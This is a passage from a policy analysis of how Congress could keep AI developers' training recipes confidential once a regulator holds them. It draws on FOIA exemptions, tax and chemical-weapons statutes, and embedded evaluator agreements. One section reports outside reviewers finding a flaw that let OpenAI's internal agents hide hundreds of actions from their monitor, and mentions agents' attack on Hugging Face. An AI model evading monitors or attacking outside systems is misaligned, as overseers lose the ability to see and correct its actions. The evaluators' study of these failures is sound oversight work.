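| Government liability for untraced leaks | The financial loss from a leak | The leak itself, use as evidence | Public money, perhaps for losses officials did not cause |
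| Reading on the developer's premises | Public release, sharing, theft from the regulator | What inspectors remember or write down | Evidence, later review and independence |
| Filing in stages, with limits on use and retention | All five, because officials hold less for less time | Most of the risk for a developer under suspicion | Officials may miss a well-hidden agent |

### A ban on release

Congress could bring recipes under FOIA's Exemption 3 by passing a separate statute that protects them. The statute would have to leave officials no discretion over withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of information to be withheld. Since October 2009, a new statute must also cite Exemption 3 expressly.

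In court, the agency then only has to show that the statute qualifies and covers the document. A journalist who asked for the recipe of a long-retired model would probably lose, even if its release would no longer harm the developer.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is one model. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to encourage the owners of power grids, pipelines and similar systems to tell the government about their weaknesses. If a company volunteers this information and includes a short statement claiming protection, officials may not release it under FOIA, and state and local governments that receive it may not release it under their own records laws. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job.

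The 2002 Act also bars anyone from using the information directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, provided the company submitted it in good faith. Senator Patrick Leahy objected at the time that this would let companies hide their own failings. The Act partly meets his objection, because authorities may still use facts they obtain independently and may use a submission in a criminal investigation.

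An AI law couldn't copy the Act unchanged, because the Act protects only information submitted voluntarily. It excludes information that an agency compels or that companies submit to get a licence or permit. The Department of Justice's list of statutes that courts have accepted under Exemption 3 includes better models for compelled filings. One statute protects material that companies give the Federal Trade Commission under compulsory process, or voluntarily in place of it. Another protects the notices that companies file before large mergers.

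Exceptions can undo much of a ban on disclosure. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which lets international inspectors into American factories, exempts confidential business information from FOIA requests. An official who wilfully makes an unauthorized disclosure faces up to five years in prison. But the government must disclose such information when it decides that doing so is in the national interest, normally after giving the company 30 days' notice and a chance to object.

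A ban on disclosure also does little to stop theft. In 2024, an intruder may have read chemical plants' files held by CISA, even though those files had statutory protection.

How much information the public loses depends on how broadly Congress writes the ban on disclosure. In *Church of Scientology v. IRS* (1987), the Supreme Court held that tax return information stays secret even if officials delete the details that identify the taxpayer. Under an equally broad AI law, a journalist might not be able to get even a redacted page concluding that a model described as a code completer was actually an agent. Congress could avoid this by protecting only the tasks, rewards, training schedule, data proportions and detailed architecture. Total compute and the safety results would stay under Exemption 4, which would give a requester a better chance of obtaining them.

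### A right to sue

Section 6103 of the US tax code forbids officials, and many contractors and other recipients, to disclose tax returns and related information unless the code authorises it. Section 7431 lets the taxpayer sue the United States for damages if a federal employee knowingly or negligently breaks this rule.

The taxpayer can recover $1,000 for each unlawful act or the actual loss, whichever is greater. Punitive damages are available on top of the actual loss if the act was wilful or grossly negligent. The taxpayer has two years to sue after discovering the unlawful act.

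Under a law like Section 7431, an AI developer would not have to argue over sovereign immunity. The law would cover unauthorised inspection as well as disclosure, so an official who opened a recipe file to help a former employer would break the law even if they told no one what was in it.

If a contractor rather than a federal employee leaks tax records, the taxpayer has to sue the contractor instead of the government. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to journalists, was sentenced to five years in prison in January 2024. Few contractors could pay for the loss of a recipe, so an AI law would need to make the government liable for leaks by its contractors.

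The fixed sum would also need to change. An award of $1,000 would barely compensate a developer that had lost a recipe worth $1 billion, and the developer would find it hard to prove its actual loss. Congress could set a minimum award based on what the developer spent on the experiments behind the recipe, which its accounts should show.

A right to sue doesn't help when the law permits the sharing. The tax code limits sharing with Congress more than EPA's rules do, since the tax committees may receive information identifying a taxpayer only in closed session unless the taxpayer consents. Yet in December 2022 one of those committees voted to publish six years of Trump's returns. It is also unclear whether a court would treat a hacker's theft as a disclosure by the agency, so an AI law should settle this.

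The main danger for oversight is that officials will be too cautious. An official who has found a dangerous training method might hesitate to warn another agency. Section 7431 reduces this problem by excusing disclosures that result from a good-faith misreading of the confidentiality rule.

### Paying for leaks that are hard to trace

A right to sue is little use to a developer that can't show how a competitor learned its methods. Congress addressed this problem in the chemical weapons law by shifting the burden of proof. A company that claims compensation for a taking must first present enough evidence to support a finding that an inspector took or divulged its proprietary information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim, and it cannot plead sovereign immunity.

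The law requires the court to consider evidence including the value of the information and "the emergence of technology elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection". An AI developer could cite the second if a competitor's model acquired the same unusual skill three months after officials read the recipe. But the model might have acquired the skill without any leak, so the government might pay for losses that its inspectors didn't cause.

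Congress would have to adapt two parts of the text. The shifted burden of proof covers only officials and inspectors of the international organisation that enforces the treaty, so an AI law would have to extend it to the regulator's own staff and contractors. A company must also give a year's notice before bringing a takings claim, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy and other means. That delay makes little sense for a domestic leak, and a start-up might go out of business while it waits.

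Government liability for leaks could greatly reduce a developer's expected loss if the compensation were generous. With the invented figures for a $1 billion recipe, raising the share of its loss that the developer could recover from 10% to 90% would cut the average cost of filing from $12.8 million to about $1.4 million. But liability doesn't prevent the leak, and taxpayers would bear the cost. A regulator with a tight budget might also ask for fewer recipes.

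An AI law could easily copy the annual reporting requirement in the chemical weapons law. Every year the President must tell Congress how many inspections took place, who claims to have lost trade secrets, and what the government did about those claims. An AI regulator could report any leaks along with the number of recipes it held. Developers would then have some evidence of the leak rate, which they can now only guess.

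### Reading the recipe without taking it

Whether FOIA reaches a recipe that officials only read on the developer's premises depends on what counts as an agency record.

*Forsham v. Harris* (1980) concerned a study of diabetes treatments that private doctors ran with federal grants. The results suggested that one drug increased deaths from heart disease. Other doctors disputed this and requested the raw data. An outside society had access to the data under a federal contract to assess the study, but the government had not exercised its own right to obtain them. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records, because no agency had created or obtained them.

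In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a publisher wanted copies of court decisions that the department had received in tax cases. The Court required that the agency have created or obtained the document, and that it control the document when the request arrives. Control means that the agency obtained the document in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. The department had to hand over the decisions, even though judges had written them and the public could get them from the courts.

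A recipe that an official reads on a developer's screen without taking a copy looks more like the diabetes data. But neither case involved a regulator that had read a private document and based a decision on it. Some lower courts consider how much officials read or relied on a document. If the regulator could open the file from its own office at any time, a judge might find that it had obtained the recipe. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding papers that officials only read on site from FOIA. It could also open them to FOIA requests, as it did in 1998 with some federally funded research data.

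Inspectors' notes are agency records, so Exemption 4 or a new ban on release would have to protect any technical details in them.

A regulator that leaves the recipe with the developer gives up evidence. Six months later the developer might produce a different set of reward functions, and the inspector would have only notes to compare them with. Officials could keep a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that doesn't contain the file's text but would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The law would also have to make the developer preserve the original. Otherwise officials might be able to prove that a file had changed but couldn't read the earlier version.

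Later review would still be harder, because a judge, a second expert or a new official who doubted the inspector's conclusion would have to go back to the developer. The developer would also control the room, the computers and the employees who answered questions, so inspectors would depend on the company they were checking.

Rules agreed in advance can limit what inspectors see. Under the chemical weapons law, agreements for individual sites list which records, computers and data inspectors may and may not examine. The owner can take part in the preparations. If the owner later refuses entry, the government can ask a judge for a warrant.

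### What outsiders have seen by agreement

AI developers have started to let outsiders examine sensitive systems from the inside. Two researchers, one from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety group), spent three weeks in July and August 2026 testing how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents for misbehaviour. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), they had access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

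METR's reviewers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published an account on 22 October. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that the flaws included a way for agents to hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim. Outsiders who can read the code can evidently find serious flaws, but they may be unable to check the fixes after they leave.

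According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR presented the exercise as a pilot of deep access, not as full public transparency. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, shows what terms such access can involve. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information. It allowed them to publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100.

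The three investigators took no payment and stood by their conclusions. But they disclosed that they had worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about that.

More recent agreements give evaluators access to material closer to the training recipe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR would see saved versions of the model and records of training sessions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive to give evaluators the same access as employees.

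Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It may also ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

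Disputes over access have already begun. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that another evaluator, Apollo Research, had complained that OpenAI narrowed its project. The limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

These agreements can't show how a developer would respond to a compulsory filing, because OpenAI invited the outsiders, agreed to the subjects and could have refused. METR's October report concerned a monitoring system, not the reward functions behind a product. METR also isn't a federal agency, so the exercise didn't test FOIA or the Trade Secrets Act. Even if nothing leaked in three weeks, that would be little evidence that a regulator could keep several developers' recipes secret for years.

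### Summaries for all, detail on suspicion

The chemical weapons law is also a model for filing in stages. Companies that handle the listed chemicals report only the minimum that the international inspectors need, and the inspectors check those reports during routine inspections. A challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, requires more justification, and if the owner refuses consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

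An AI regulator could start by asking every developer a few narrow questions about its training. If the answers didn't match the product's behaviour, or an employee reported a lie, officials could demand a sample of item (c), the reinforcement learning tasks and reward functions. They would ask for the rest only if the sample didn't settle the question.

The weakness is that a developer that hides an agent well might never arouse suspicion. Random checks would help. Under the chemical weapons law, inspectors choose some of the sites that handle less dangerous chemicals at random. If an AI regulator gave each developer a 20% chance of a detailed check every year, the chance of at least one check in five years would be about 67%:

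1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Deleting the recipe quickly would reduce the risk further. Suppose officials keep it for *T* years, with the same invented figures as before. The yearly leak rate *r* is 0.01 and the yearly decay rate *d* is 0.69, so the expected loss becomes:

$12.8 million × (1 − e^(−(*r* + *d*)*T*))

A fixed deadline for regulators to delete the recipe would give developers more certainty than Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which requires deletion only when authorities no longer need the data. A regulator's keeping the recipe for one year would cost the developer about $6.5 million on average, compared with about $0.7 million for one month. Officials would need the power to extend the deadline during an investigation, and the developer would have to keep its own copy.

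Limits on use are more controversial, and Congress has taken opposite approaches to them. The 2002 infrastructure law keeps submissions out of civil lawsuits, while the chemical weapons law requires officials to share information with other federal agencies to enforce any law. A developer might list its data sources more honestly if officials couldn't use the list in a copyright case. Copyright owners would lose some government help, but they could still demand the list in their own lawsuits. A limit on use shouldn't prevent the regulator from proving that the product is an agent.

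A rule against using one developer's methods to advise another would hinder oversight less, though it would be hard to enforce. The regulator could take officials who have read a recipe off competitors' cases and make them wait before working for a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for outside evaluators.

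### Who would check the regulator?

Stronger secrecy protects the regulator from embarrassment as well as the developer from competitors. If officials misunderstood a recipe or were too friendly with the company, they might approve a dangerous agent, and no outsider would know. Letting officials inspect a recipe without keeping a copy makes this worse, because the agency's files would contain little for a court or journalist to find later.

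The law could let independent reviewers see what the public can't. Under the chemical weapons law, a committee of Congress can obtain confidential information if either its chair or its most senior minority member requests it in writing, so the party out of power can check the government's work. Members and staff may not disclose the information further unless the law allows it. An inspector general or a small expert panel could also reread some recipes on the developers' premises, so no extra copies would be needed.

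But the public would then have to trust the reviewers. The regulator could publish its conclusions to give people more information to judge from. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims and report the results publicly. For example, a regulator could publish a developer's claim that no training task lasted more than ten steps, and state whether the recipe supported it, without revealing any task or reward.

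The regulator could also publish the limits of its inspection. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain the conditions of its work as essential. For a regulator, this would mean listing which parts of the recipe it requested, which its staff read and which the developer withheld. Readers could then judge how thorough the inspection was.

Congress could have the recipe itself published after a delay. After five years, a recipe would retain about 3% of its value if that value halved every year, but about 31% if it halved every three years, so one fixed delay wouldn't suit every recipe. Congress would have to announce the delay before developers filed, because publishing a recipe in breach of an earlier promise of confidentiality might require compensation under the Monsanto decision.

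Some recipes would still be dangerous long after they had lost their commercial value. The law would need an exception that extends secrecy for them, but officials could misuse it to hide their own mistakes, so someone outside the regulator should decide when it applies.
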